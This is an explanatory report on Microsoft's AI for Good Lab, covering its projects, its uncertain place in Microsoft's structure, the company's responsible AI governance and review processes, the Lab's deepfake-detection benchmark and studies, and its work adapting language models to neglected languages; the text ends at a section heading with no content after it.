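# Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and its place in the company's responsible AI structure

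## What the AI for Good Lab is and where it sits in Microsoft

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab is a team of data scientists who apply artificial intelligence to humanitarian, environmental and health problems, usually with an outside organisation that knows the problem but cannot build the model. The team also makes test material for software that detects deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered media that impersonates a real person). "AI for good" usually means using AI for socially useful ends. It is easy to confuse with "responsible AI", which means controlling the risks of the AI that a company builds and sells.

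A company can do AI for good without practicing responsible AI, and the reverse. It could map floods for relief agencies and still release a poorly tested chatbot, or test every product carefully and never lend a data scientist to a charity. But a single project can involve both. In an August 2025 interview that Microsoft published, the Lab's director described a tool that checks smartphone videos for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies that can cause blindness. Offering the tool to clinics that have no children's eye specialist is AI for good, while measuring how often it misses a sick child and deciding whether that rate is tolerable is responsible AI.

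Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and its AI for Good Lab have different jobs. The job advert *Director of Public Policy, Office of Responsible AI* assigns internal AI policy and the running of Microsoft's governance system to that office. None of the Lab's own adverts gives the Lab either task.

### History and size

Microsoft (2025) dates the Lab's launch to 2018, but the data behind the team's Microsoft Research web page, *AI For Good Lab* (2020), give March 2019. Juan M. Lavista Ferres, a corporate vice president and Microsoft's chief data scientist, cofounded the Lab and directs it. According to Microsoft's biography of him, he joined the company in 2009 to run randomised controlled experiments for teams across it, and later led a data-mining unit at Bing. Before joining Microsoft, he spent six years at the Inter-American Development Bank, using data to check whether anti-poverty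 programmes worked.

*Juan Lavista Ferres*, a profile from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, traces the Lab to his research on sudden infant death syndrome, which appeared in the journal *Pediatrics* and encouraged the team to take on other subjects. An older biography, Singularity University's *Juan Miguel Lavista*, describes a team doing research for Microsoft programmes such as AI for Earth.

The Lab has its headquarters in Redmond and other offices in New York, Abu Dhabi, Nairobi, Strasbourg and Uruguay. In March 2026 its web page listed 39 people and more than 150 publications. Microsoft says the Lab has undertaken over 350 projects, which is about fifty a year over the seven years of work mentioned in the biography. With a staff of that size, many of the projects must be small or rely heavily on the partner. The count also doesn't show how many of the projects are still in use. In the 2025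 interview, Lavista Ferres said the definition of impact is unique to each project, though the general test is whether people's lives have improved. That is a reasonable way to judge a single project, but it makes the total hard to interpret, since a finished research paper and a working disaster-response system each count as one project.

### How a project runs

Lavista Ferres told Microsoft's interviewer that the Lab exists because most of the world's AI expertise is in technology and finance, and organisations working on social problems often have neither the specialists nor the computing power. The Lab lends them both, and the partner brings the problem and knowledge of the subject. He described the Lab's role to Pizzuto in the words that became the title of their interview for the United Nations' telecommunications agency, *We bring the AI talent to those problems*.

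*AI For Good Lab* (octalita, 2023), a Microsoft employee's post on a company forum, describes the lab as combining partners' specialised data, such as satellite images and sound recordings, with data that only Microsoft holds.

One project can lead to a request for another. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported in 2024 that Microsoft researchers had used machine learning to help marine biologists find patterns in underwater recordings of beluga whales. Another group heard about the work and asked whether the same approach could identify banned weapons in audio from the Syrian war, and it could.

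The Lab worked with the Carter Center, the nonprofit that former US president Jimmy Carter founded, which wanted a nearly real-time picture of potential conflicts around the world. Many analysts had been reading news reports, sometimes in several languages, and judging what each one described. The Lab applied natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to the dataset the Center had been using, and built models that sorted reports by whether they described a conflict and, if so, what type. Lavista Ferres told GeekWire that the models did this as well as the experts, who could then spend their time on what the data meant. The Center put the system into production, and the two organisations continued to work together.

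Such projects tend to stall at that last step. Lavista Ferres distinguished sharply between solving a problem in theory and solving it in practice, and said the Lab needs partners who can run a model themselves once it is built. The Carter Center evidently could. Still, this is the director's account of his own team's success, given while he was promoting a book about the Lab, and GeekWire printed no error rates with it. Error rates matter here because if analysts stop reading the raw reports, they may never learn of a conflict that the model misses.

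The Lab also maps floods, using a model trained on ten years of satellite radar data. Unlike ordinary satellite photography, radar works at night and through cloud. In Ethiopia, according to Lavista Ferres, the model found nearly three times more flood-prone area than existing datasets. After the Kenyan floods of May 2024, the Lab used it to estimate that 75,000 hectares, about 2% of the country's cropland, were flooded or at risk. He named partners in both countries and at the United Nations, and said the aim was real-time response. But he did not describe any decision that someone made because of the maps, so the evidence shows that the tool has been used but not what effect it had.

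### Who the Lab answers to

No public source settles which part of Microsoft the Lab belongs to. The two serious candidates are Microsoft Research, the company's general research organisation, and Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs (known internally as CELA), the legal and policy organisation under Brad Smith. Smith was still Microsoft's vice chair and president in September 2026, when he spoke on the panel covered in GZERO Media's *AI’s role in wildfire detection, healthcare, and education* (2026).

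The best evidence that the Lab sits in CELA is the hashtag "#CELA" in its job adverts. It appears below the list of qualifications in Microsoft's *Senior Research Scientist* (2024), for a post at the Lab's new Abu Dhabi office; *Senior Research Scientist (ML, AI for Good Lab - Social Impact)* (2025), for a post in Strasbourg or Redmond; and *AI for Good Research Lab*, for internships in Nairobi. The tag is unlikely to be a clerical slip, because it recurs across three countries and at least eleven months. It presumably marks the organisation that is hiring, but it could mark only the recruiters who handle the vacancy.

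Smith's public involvement with the Lab is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because he speaks for Microsoft on many subjects. A quotation from him appears near the top of the Lab's web page, he wrote the foreword to its 2024 book, and on the podcast *Tools & Weapons* he and Lavista Ferres discussed Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report, a set of estimates of how widely people use AI.

One job advert points to Microsoft Research as the Lab's parent. Microsoft's *Partner Research Scientist, AI For Good*, open until June 2024, has no CELA tag and begins with a paragraph about research careers at Microsoft and its "network of world-class research labs" before turning to the Lab. The Lab may have moved from Microsoft Research to CELA between that summer and November, when the Abu Dhabi advert appeared, or a recruiter may have pasted in the standard opening for scientists' jobs. The second explanation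 is simpler, because Microsoft also filed the Abu Dhabi post under "Research Sciences" but still tagged it CELA. A later advert, Microsoft's *Principal Applied AI and Data Scientist* (2026), has neither the tag nor the paragraph.

The Lab's presence on the Microsoft Research website is weak evidence that it belongs to Microsoft Research. Microsoft Research introduces the site as a place to explore "research at Microsoft", which is broader than one organisation. The site also hosts Microsoft's *Azure Research* (2014), the page of a group named after the company's cloud business. The Lab's published papers are also weak evidence, since any employer can let its scientists publish. Microsoft Research and CELA are separate units, because Microsoft has advertised for a lawyer to join a CELA team that serves Microsoft Research as its client.

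Their purposes also differ, at least in emphasis. Microsoft Research sorts the work on its home page by scientific field, from algorithms to quantum computing, and the 2024 advert refers to pursuing innovation across technical disciplines. The Lab starts from other people's problems. Its stated mission is to be a top "applied research and data visualization" lab and a blueprint for others, and in the Abu Dhabi advert Microsoft calls it a "storyteller and trusted advisor" to leaders inside and outside the company. That description seems more typical of a corporate affairs team than of a pure research group. Their work still overlaps, however. Microsoft asks the Lab's Nairobi interns to advance the state of the art in computer science, and the team's results have appeared in *Nature Communications* and *JAMA Ophthalmology*.

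The Lab is more likely to be part of CELA, though this inference rests mostly on those three tags. If it is correct, the Lab shares a parent with the Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft's *Assistant General Counsel, Responsible AI* (2025) explicitly places in CELA. A shared parent would not give the Lab any authority over Microsoft's products, or the office any part in choosing the Lab's projects.

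### Microsoft Elevate and the AI Economy Institute

In July 2025 Microsoft reorganised much of its charitable work and announced Microsoft Elevate, the successor to Microsoft Philanthropies and to Tech for Social Impact, a team that supported nonprofits. Elevate combines donations, technical support and sales to schools, community colleges and nonprofits in one organisation. The sales make Elevate partly a business, and Microsoft promises to put a share of the profits back into nonprofit programmes. The company also pledged more than $4 billion over five years in cash and in AI and cloud technology.

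In the announcement, Microsoft mentioned the Lab's "evolution" as part of a broader effort to use AI for good and listed its support for responsible AI as a further item. It put neither under Elevate, although GeekWire had called the Lab "philanthropic" the year before.

The Lab did gain a think tank, the AI Economy Institute. Microsoft introduced it in the same announcement, describing it as "housed within the AI for Good Lab", though it had begun work that January. The Institute pays outside academics to study how AI is changing work, education and productivity, and Microsoft expects the results to inform its strategy and its dealings with governments. Microsoft's *AI For Good Lab*, a page that presents the Institute under the Lab's name, records that the first group had 24 scholars working on 14 projects, mostly about universities. In the second call for proposals, *AI Economy Institute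 (AIEI) Program*, Microsoft wrote that it had founded the Institute to support the diffusion of AI. That aim fits a little awkwardly with the Lab's work on flood maps and eye disease, since Microsoft also makes money by spreading AI.

The Institute was still active in late 2026. Microsoft's *AI Economy Institute* (2025), a page last revised in November 2026, includes a fourth call for proposals, on AI and jobs, which opened on 19 October and offered $75,000 to each chosen project. It is harder to tell whether the Institute is still part of the Lab. It now has its own group page, where Microsoft calls it the company's "flagship think tank" and does not mention the Lab in the description. The March 2026 version of *AI Economy Institute* on Microsoft's corporate responsibility site links to the Lab and to Elevate side by side.

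The Lab and the Institute still share staff, however. Lavista Ferres's biography, which was still online in September 2026, lists him as director of both. Ursula Hardy, the only staff member on the Institute's own page, was also on the Lab's staff list in March 2026. The Lab's work has also moved closer to the Institute's. In the March 2026 advert, Microsoft included the spread of AI and its economic opportunities in the Lab's portfolio, alongside disaster response. Microsoft has not announced a separation, so the Institute is probably still part of the Lab in practice, although the company no longer introduces it that way.

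## How Microsoft governs its own AI, and the Lab's part in it

The Office of Responsible AI sets the rules for Microsoft's own AI, working with executives and staff across the company, and a board committee oversees the work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the third in a yearly series, describes this arrangement in detail. Because the company is describing itself, the report is good evidence of who holds which job but much weaker evidence of how well they do it.

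### Who decides what

The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee hears regularly from the company's responsible AI leaders. Below the board, the Responsible AI Council meets every quarter to oversee the programme. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, lead the Council, and its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes these vice presidents as accountable for whether their own groups follow the rules.

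Each vice president relies on a division lead, who turns policy changes into work for the division's teams. The leads work with "champions", employees inside the product groups who help colleagues apply the rules day to day. An engineer adding a feature to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would presumably deal with a champion long before anyone on the Council heard of the feature.

The Office of Responsible AI, under Chief Responsible AI Officer Natasha Crampton, manages this network and advises teams on law and regulation. It also starts new policy. When it finds a gap, perhaps because of a new law or an incident, it consults researchers, engineers and lawyers about how to fill it, while a separate engineering team builds the tools and technical instructions that staff will need. Much of the testing happens outside both groups. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which works independently of the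 product teams, attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses. It ran more than 100 operations in 2025, up from 67 the year before.

Neither report explains who makes the final decision when a product team and the Office disagree. The Council seems most likely, but this is a guess.

The Office's exact place within CELA, Smith's legal and policy organisation, is uncertain. When Microsoft announced the 2025 report, the two signatories were Crampton and Teresa Hutson, corporate vice president of the Trusted Technology Group. The Office may therefore be part of Hutson's group, though signing a report together doesn't mean that one executive works for the other. Either way, the reviewers work outside the engineering divisions whose products they review. However, Smith heads the organisation they work in and also co-leads the Council that oversees the whole programme.

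### The Responsible AI Standard

The Responsible AI Standard turns Microsoft's six AI principles into instructions for staff, since the principles alone do not specify what an engineer should test before a release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) lists the principles as transparency, accountability, fairness, inclusiveness, reliability and safety, and privacy and security.

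Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019, then revised it and released it publicly in 2022. In 2023 it added requirements for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. More guidance followed as products became able to remember users and operate computers for them. By 2025 staff had a Standard and a growing number of supplements, and over the following year Microsoft rebuilt the Standard so that new rules would be easier to add. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws to test the design.

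The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft makes itself, including custom systems for particular customers. The Deployer Chapter, which has no predecessor, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft puts to use, either for its own employees or for the public through its websites and products. If Microsoft bought another firm's software to sort job applications, for example, this chapter would require the team responsible to assess the software and the risks of using it for that purpose, watch for problems afterwards and tell users about its limits. Microsoft also bans some uses.

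In the Developer Chapter, Microsoft separates core requirements from scenario requirements. Core requirements apply to everything at a given level of the technology, such as models, platforms on which customers build, or finished applications. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out what it can do and how people might use it. What the team learns determines what else it must do. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as the most advanced models or AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions).

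A chatbot that remembers its users and holds long personal conversations would have to meet both the core requirements for applications and the new Sensitive Interactions Policy. That policy requires techniques to stop the chatbot from behaving as if it were human. It also requires limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Keeping this policy separate from the core requirements lets Microsoft change the rules for one scenario without rewriting the rest.

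### Sensitive Uses review

Some systems get a closer look because of what they could do to people. A Microsoft team must report a system for Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, a risk with safety alert systems in factories;
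- restrict or undermine human rights, as computer vision in public spaces could if it discouraged people from assembling.

The word "misuse" matters here. A team cannot avoid review simply because it means no harm.

Specialists from the Office then work through the risks with the team and set requirements, which are often stricter than the Standard's baseline. Microsoft's 2025 report gives the example of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main worry was that the draft might include something the radiologist had not found, or leave out where in the body a finding was. Practising radiologists helped measure these errors. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the team left the feature off by default and made it impossible to file a draft in a patient's record until the radiologist approved it.

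The team then tried the feature on 40,000 reports from more than 100 radiologists before releasing it more widely. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since a tired radiologist might approve a bad draft. But the case shows that a review can change how a product works.

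From July 2025 to June 2026 the Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases, nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30% involved AI agents or similar features, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for customers. Microsoft does not publish how many cases it turned down or sent back for changes, so the totals show that teams use the process but not how often it stops a project.

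Over the same twelve months, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, a separate process from Sensitive Uses review. Any product that uses generative AI needs a pre-release review, even if it only tidies up meeting notes. Staff begin by answering a few factual questions that determine which requirements apply. An older kind of statistical model that ranked patients for treatment would need only a Sensitive Uses review. Some products need both. Copilot Health, which uses generative AI to answer people's health questions, went through Sensitive Uses review and presumably appears in both totals, so adding them would count it twice.

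### Where the Lab appears

In the 2026 report, Microsoft names the AI for Good Lab in only one passage, about languages that AI serves poorly. It credits the Lab with helping to lead a call for projects and with developing a way to adapt models to these languages. The passage is in the chapter on Microsoft's contributions to the wider world, rather than the chapters on how the company builds, releases and uses AI. Microsoft does not say anywhere in the report that the Lab helps write the Standard, test products or approve releases.

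The 2025 report describes a more operational role for the Lab. Around the 2024 elections, the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, whose job is to find and disrupt foreign influence campaigns, worked with "the AI for Good team", presumably the Lab, on better ways to detect deepfakes. Microsoft describes this work in its chapter on managing AI risks, so the Lab has helped with at least one problem that the responsible AI programme covers. But helping the Center detect fakes from hostile campaigns did not give the Lab a say in what Microsoft's own image generators may produce.

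Elsewhere in the 2025 report, Microsoft gives examples of teams with critical functions in identifying, measuring and managing AI risks: Microsoft Research, the AI Red Team, the responsible AI engineering team and Aether, an internal group of scientists and engineers that advises on AI. The Lab is not among them. Microsoft tagged its blog post announcing the report "AI for Good Lab", but a blog tag is little evidence of a role in governance.

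The Lab's absence from the rule-making chapters is some evidence that it has no formal role in making the rules. Microsoft credits small contributors in the 2026 report, including an online safety company that helped it run sessions with 131 students. It would have little reason to leave out its own Lab if the Lab had a formal role. Informal influence is harder to rule out. Microsoft does not name the 30 or so teams that helped rebuild the Standard, and the Lab could have been one of them. It also names only the two leaders of the Council, which draws its members from corporate vice presidents. Lavista Ferres holds that rank, so he could be a member.

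The Lab also has an indirect presence through the AI Diffusion Report. Microsoft begins its review of the year's trends by citing that series, which its notes link to the AI Economy Institute, as evidence of a widening gap in who uses and benefits from AI. It then lists what the responsible AI programme has done in response, including rebuilding the Standard. It connects the rebuilding to the general pace of AI innovation and adoption, and its work on languages to uneven adoption. Microsoft uses the report's estimates to help describe the problem, but does not trace any particular requirement to them.

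### A research group with a clearer route into testing

Microsoft Research's Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC) is a useful comparison because Microsoft does describe how the center's research entered the company's testing. STAC's researchers and linguists study how to measure the risks of generative AI. This is difficult partly because people disagree about what a word like "demeaning" covers, so two teams could test the same chatbot for demeaning language and get different results.

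Microsoft explained in 2025 that STAC addresses this problem by borrowing methods from the social sciences. Experts first write a thorough definition of the risk. They then build tests from it, label the system's responses, and combine the labels into a score. Each step needs its own check that the researchers are still measuring what they set out to measure, because a score could look precise but measure the wrong thing.

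Microsoft says its approach to developing automated evaluations is based on this work. In June 2026 it released ASSERT, an open-source testing tool that builds on STAC's framework. A developer gives the tool a rule in ordinary language, such as "ask the user before sending an email". ASSERT breaks the rule into more specific behaviours, which the developer can inspect, and then generates test cases, runs them on the AI system and scores the results. The tool works inside Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, where developers can run the tests before release and keep running them afterwards.

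This account connects a research method to a tool that outsiders can examine, though it is Microsoft's own and does not show how many products changed because of a STAC-based test. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report contains a similar account for the Lab. The description of the deepfake work comes closest, but it omits the method and what became of the work.

### Whether the Standard covers the Lab's own projects

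The Lab may have to follow the rules even if it has no part in writing them. Microsoft says the Standard applies to the models, platforms and applications it develops and deploys, and mentions no exemption for charitable work. In the 2025 report, Microsoft likewise applied Sensitive Uses review to AI "developed or deployed by Microsoft", whether generative or not. The Lab's scientists work for Microsoft, so on a plain reading the models they train are developed by Microsoft.

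Being a research team would not obviously exempt the Lab either. The Sensitive Uses team received more cases involving scientific research in 2024 than in earlier years. Microsoft also gives "systems designed to detect health conditions" as an example of systems that could cause significant injury, and the Lab's tool for finding eye disease in premature babies is one such system.

The Standard probably covers the Lab's projects. The main doubt is whether it still applies once a partner runs the finished model, as when a relief agency takes over a flood model. Microsoft has handled a similar case by placing the custom systems it builds for customers under the Developer Chapter. A charity that gets a model for free is not quite a customer, but the people the model affects face the same risks, and neither report suggests that Microsoft applies a lower standard to models it gives away. None of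 this shows how consistently the Lab has applied the Standard across its more than 350 projects.

To see how the review criteria might apply to humanitarian AI, suppose the Lab builds a model that compares satellite images from before and after an earthquake and marks collapsed buildings. If a government used the map to decide which families qualified for rebuilding grants, an error could leave a family without a home. That would be a consequential effect on the family's life opportunities. If an aid agency used the map only to estimate how many tents to order, this criterion would probably not apply.

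The risk of injury is easier to see. If 1,000 buildings have collapsed and the model finds 90% of them, it misses 100. If rescuers search only the marked buildings, people trapped in the others may die. The human rights criterion would matter less after an earthquake than in a war, where an armed group could use the same kind of map to find buildings that were still standing and attack them. Since one criterion is enough, the model should go to review on the risk of injury alone. The reviewers might then ask the Lab to measure errors separately for different kinds of building, or to tell rescuers not to treat an unmarked building as safe.

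Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report describes a review of a Lab project, but this is very weak evidence that none took place. Microsoft's 2026 case studies name only two systems that went through Sensitive Uses review, Copilot Health and an office agent called Copilot Cowork, out of more than 450 cases that year. If the company had picked its examples at random, any given case would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of appearing. The chance for a Lab project was probably lower still, because Microsoft is likely to prefer products that its customers know. Better evidence would have to come from the projects themselves. A model card, which explains what a model is for and where it fails, would show that the Lab had documented a system, but only a statement about the review itself would show that the Office had examined it.

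## Whether the Lab's work changes products and rules

A team with no formal role in governing Microsoft's AI could still influence it if a product group used one of the team's models or a policy team acted on one of its findings. The best evidence would be a statement from the people behind a product or internal rule that they used the Lab's work. Adoption by a government or another organisation shows that the work is useful, but not that Microsoft changed anything. Publication alone is the weakest evidence, because a paper or free dataset can be published without anyone using it.

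These are tests of influence, not of merit. A flood map that saves lives in Kenya could still fail the test of internal reliance.

### The MNW benchmark

The Lab's main public contribution to deepfake detection is MNW, a benchmark of test items that developers can use to compare their detectors. The Lab built it with Northwestern University and WITNESS, a human rights nonprofit, and the name comes from the partners' initials.

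Older test sets usually had many examples from a few generators, as Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*. This is a problem because each generator leaves its own subtle traces, and a detector that has learned one set may miss another. MNW instead has a few examples from each of many generators: 250 images from each of 43 image generators, and ten videos from each of 27 video systems. For audio, Northwestern's researchers made 250 voice clips with each of 40 methods. They also made three altered copies of every clip by adding random noise, adding background sounds or stretching the recording in time.

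MNW contains 40,000 audio clips and more than 11,000 images and videos. It is usually described as having "over 50,000" items, which is accurate, but 30,000 of them are altered copies of other items. The copies are still useful because a forger might add traffic noise to a fake phone call to hide its flaws. The Lab also added 250 images altered with attackers' methods to fool detectors.

The benchmark's real cases are its main source of media that have been compressed and cropped on social networks. WITNESS collected these cases from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders who had asked experts to examine suspicious media. The experts labelled each item likely manipulated, likely authentic or inconclusive. These labels are judgements, whereas the benchmark's makers know the origin of the generated items.

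The partners promised regular updates, and Microsoft dates the latest to spring 2026. Their terms forbid training on the benchmark or using it commercially. A company that trained its detector on the test items could get a high score without having a better detector, and the partners admit they cannot prevent this. In the journal version, *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (2026), Roca, Postiglione and colleagues therefore advise organisations buying a detector not to test commercial products on MNW. The advice is prudent, but it discourages some of the people who most need to compare products from using the benchmark.

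The main text of the 2025 paper reports no detector scores on MNW, so it does not show how hard the test is or how well Microsoft's own detector would do. For now, the benchmark is clearly an example of published research.

### How well people and detectors spot fakes

The Lab has its own detector, which it compared with human judgement in a study built around an online game called Real or Not. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements that some 12,500 players made in one week of August 2024. Each game showed 15 images drawn at random from about 350 real and 700 AI-generated ones. The players were right 62% of the time. They did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. The three images they misjudged most often were all real, including a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan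 that only 12.6% of players got right.

The team describes 62% as slightly better than flipping a coin. That conclusion holds because the players' accuracy was similar on both kinds of image, at 63% for the AI-generated ones and roughly 60% for the real ones. The overall figure would not be enough to show this, because about two thirds of the judgements were of AI-generated images, and a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 68% while getting every real photograph wrong. The exact figure depends on the pictures, which the team chose to include both easy and difficult fakes. Newer generators would probably fool more people, as the team expects.

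The team reports that its detector was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI-generated images. The paper describes the detector as still in development and does not name any product that uses it. It also does not specify whether the detector was trained on images from the same generators used in the test.

Even 95% accuracy can be too low for some uses. If a newsroom checked 1,000 images, 100 of them fake, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both real and fake images would catch 95 fakes but also flag 45 of the 900 real images. About a third of the flagged images would be real. A forensic expert can examine a flagged image further, but a social network that labeled every flagged image "fake" would wrongly discredit many real photographs.

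### Why Microsoft puts labels before detectors

Microsoft's main approach to deepfakes is to label media at creation. One method is content provenance, a signed record attached to a file that shows where the file came from and how it has changed. Altering the record breaks the signature, but a social network or an attacker can still remove the whole record. Another method is an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the picture or sound that software can read even after some editing. The two methods work better together because a watermark can carry a reference number that leads back to a missing provenance record.

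Microsoft announced provenance and detection tools nearly five years before the release of MNW, and the announcement credited other teams without mentioning the Lab. In *New steps to combat disinformation*, Burt and Horvitz (2020) introduced a tool in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, that lets publishers attach signed records to their content. They credited it to Microsoft Research and the Azure team, working with the company's Defending Democracy Program. They also introduced Video Authenticator, which looks for the faint edges where a fake face blends into a real picture and estimates the chance of manipulation. Microsoft Research originally developed it in coordination with the company's Responsible AI team and Aether, the internal advisory group. Burt and Horvitz planned to offer Video Authenticator to news outlets and political campaigns through an outside partner.

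The Lab had a more visible part in Microsoft's 2026 study of how to tell real media from fake. The company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, commissioned the study, and its twelve authors include Lavista Ferres and Thomas Roca, who led the Lab's work on MNW. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) credits the "AI for Good team" with leading the work that found Microsoft's own detectors can usefully complement provenance for images and videos. It estimates their accuracy at around 95%, but only for known generators and when nobody has tried to fool the detector. It also cites research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult images, meaning that more than 30% of their alarms were false.

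Training can also help detectors resist some attacks. In one set of experiments, attackers who could see only a detector's answers fooled it 41% of the time. After researchers trained the detector on the attackers' images, the rate fell to 2%. Young and colleagues expect this kind of training to stop less sophisticated attackers, but not to end the contest between generators and detectors.

They nevertheless call detection a "last resort" for media that carry no provenance record, watermark or known fingerprint. One reason is that people trust a good detector more, so its rare mistakes do more damage. Another is that an attacker can use an image generator to make a near copy of a real photograph, then cast doubt on the original by showing that a detector correctly calls the copy fake. A signature on the original photograph is a much better defence against this.

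But Young and colleagues also call detectors the main line of defence against people who misuse open-source or custom-built models, since these people have no reason to label their fakes. Detection therefore matters most for media that come from outside Microsoft's products, which may be why the company is more likely to build labels than a detector into its image generators. Companies also have legal reasons to use labels. The study lists rules in California and the European Union, due to apply from August 2026, that require companies to mark the media their AI systems generate.

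This study comes closest to internal reliance. It draws on the Lab's research for its advice on detectors, including a recommendation that companies give access only to trusted partners, limit how often those partners can use a detector, and hide its confidence scores. The study also thanks Natasha Crampton, the head of the Office of Responsible AI, for her feedback, so the person in charge of Microsoft's rules had contact with the work. But its recommendations, many of which are addressed to the whole industry, do not bind any Microsoft team. It would count as internal reliance if Microsoft turned one of the recommendations on detectors into a product feature or a requirement in the Responsible AI Standard and credited the study.

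### The UK's detection tests

The British government is developing a framework for testing deepfake detectors against threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse, and plans to use it to set expectations for industry. *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, which the government published in February 2026, names Microsoft as a collaborator. If the framework used the Lab's benchmark, it would be an important case of outside adoption.

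However, Microsoft's documented contribution is fairly small. It hosted the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a four-day exercise that the government led and funded. More than 350 participants, including Interpol and technology companies, had to tell real media from fake under time pressure. The exercise took place at Microsoft's London headquarters, according to the News Media Coalition's *Deepfakes at industrial scale*. Two weeks after the first announcement, the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* listed the public bodies behind the framework, including the Home Office and the Alan Turing Institute, and mentioned Microsoft only as the challenge's host. Neither announcement mentions the Lab or MNW.

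The Lab may have helped without public credit. CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* reports that the challenge included benchmark tests as well as the live event. The organisers could have used part of MNW for those tests, though it would be an awkward choice for a programme that assesses commercial detectors, given what MNW's makers advise buyers. ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024) also records that the Home Office had already run a detection challenge by July 2024, a year before MNW came out. On this evidence, the UK has worked with Microsoft but has not adopted anything from the Lab.

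### Adapting models to neglected languages

The Lab's language work is a better candidate for transfer into products, because almost any chatbot would be more useful if it worked in more languages. Most chatbots do poorly in languages with little text online. *BYOL*, short for "Bring Your Own Language" (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), describes the Lab's method for improving chatbots in these languages, which depends on how much usable web text a language has.

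Chichewa, which people speak in Malawi, and Māori, an Indigenous language of New Zealand, have enough text to train on, though not much. For these the team starts with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and continues its training on equal parts of three kinds of text: cleaned-up writing in the language, English writing that software has translated into it, and ordinary English. Next the team trains the model on questions and answers. The result is a specialist that may have lost some of the original model's general skills, so the last step is to merge the two:

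merged model = G + α(C − G) + β(E − G)

G stands for the numerical weights of Google's basic model, C for those of Google's chat version and E for those of the language specialist. The first bracket is the change from Google's chat training, and the second is the change from the Lab's training. The team chooses α and β to set how much of each change to keep.

Before chat training and merging, the middle-sized model's average score rose from 40 to 52 on the Chichewa tests and from 36 to 48 on the Māori ones. Some of the gain may come from practice with machine-translated writing, since software translated half of the training text in each language and ten of the test sets. But on a general knowledge test translated by professionals, the merged Chichewa model scored 54%, against 45% for Google's chat model of the same size.

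Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, has too little text for this approach, so the team built a system that translates questions into English, has an English-language model answer them, and translates the answers back. Its translations scored about 4 points higher than a commercial translator's on BLEU, a 100-point scale of how closely a translation matches a reference version. The model's answers were also about 14% more accurate with this system than when the questions were asked directly in Inuktitut.

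The Lab relied on Microsoft's products in this project. To choose a translator for its Chichewa training text, the team translated 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back, then compared the results with the originals. Azure Translator came first with a BLEU score of 45, ahead of Google Translate at 42. The team also used OpenAI models through Azure to write the test sentences and clean up Inuktitut translations. The Lab's improved models were released free to the public, so anyone can use them, including Microsoft's product teams.

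Inuktitut was available in a Microsoft product years before BYOL. Microsoft added it to Microsoft Translator with the Government of Nunavut, as part of its AI for Cultural Heritage programme, according to IT World Canada's *Microsoft Translator now supports Inuktitut language*. Developers could then build the feature into their own apps through Azure. Microsoft's *Government of Nunavut preserving endangered Inuit languages and culture* (2022) reports that users were already asking for improvements. Microsoft presents the Lab's partnership with Nunavut as a continuation of this earlier work. The Translator project shows that socially minded work can end up in a commercial product, but it was not the Lab's own work.

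The Lab also pays other people to collect language data. Its first LINGUA call, for Europe, chose 11 projects covering 16 languages and dialects, from Basque to Maltese. Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call* offered each project up to $50,000, with larger sums possible, plus Azure computing credits. *LINGUA* required applicants to commit to open licences, so both Microsoft and its competitors could use the data. It names several outside models, including the Swiss model Apertus, as examples of systems that should benefit.

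The African call was larger, with more than 800 applicants from 64 countries competing for grants of up to $250,000, as Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports. The 26 winners include a legal service for women in Malawi and a Tanzanian Sign Language collection, and together cover more than 50 languages, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. The Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, joined the Lab in launching the call. Their support shows that outside organisations value the effort, but it is too early to tell whether anyone will adopt the results, since the grants were awarded only in August.

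### Tools that stay with the Lab's partners

The Carter Center's system for sorting conflict reports is a clearer case of outside adoption, because the Center put the Lab's models into production. The Lab had built the system for the Center, so its adoption is less impressive than if an unconnected organisation had chosen it over the alternatives, but it did change how the Center works.

There is little reason to expect most such tools to appear in Microsoft's products. Roca and colleagues, in their account of MNW, list solar-powered wildlife monitors for remote regions among the Lab's other projects. Such a monitor could fully succeed without adding anything to Copilot or Bing. Parts of these projects may be useful elsewhere. For example, Azure customers might want the code for reading satellite images. Working flood maps show that the Lab has such code, but they don't show that Microsoft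 has added it to Azure.

### The case for influence and the case against

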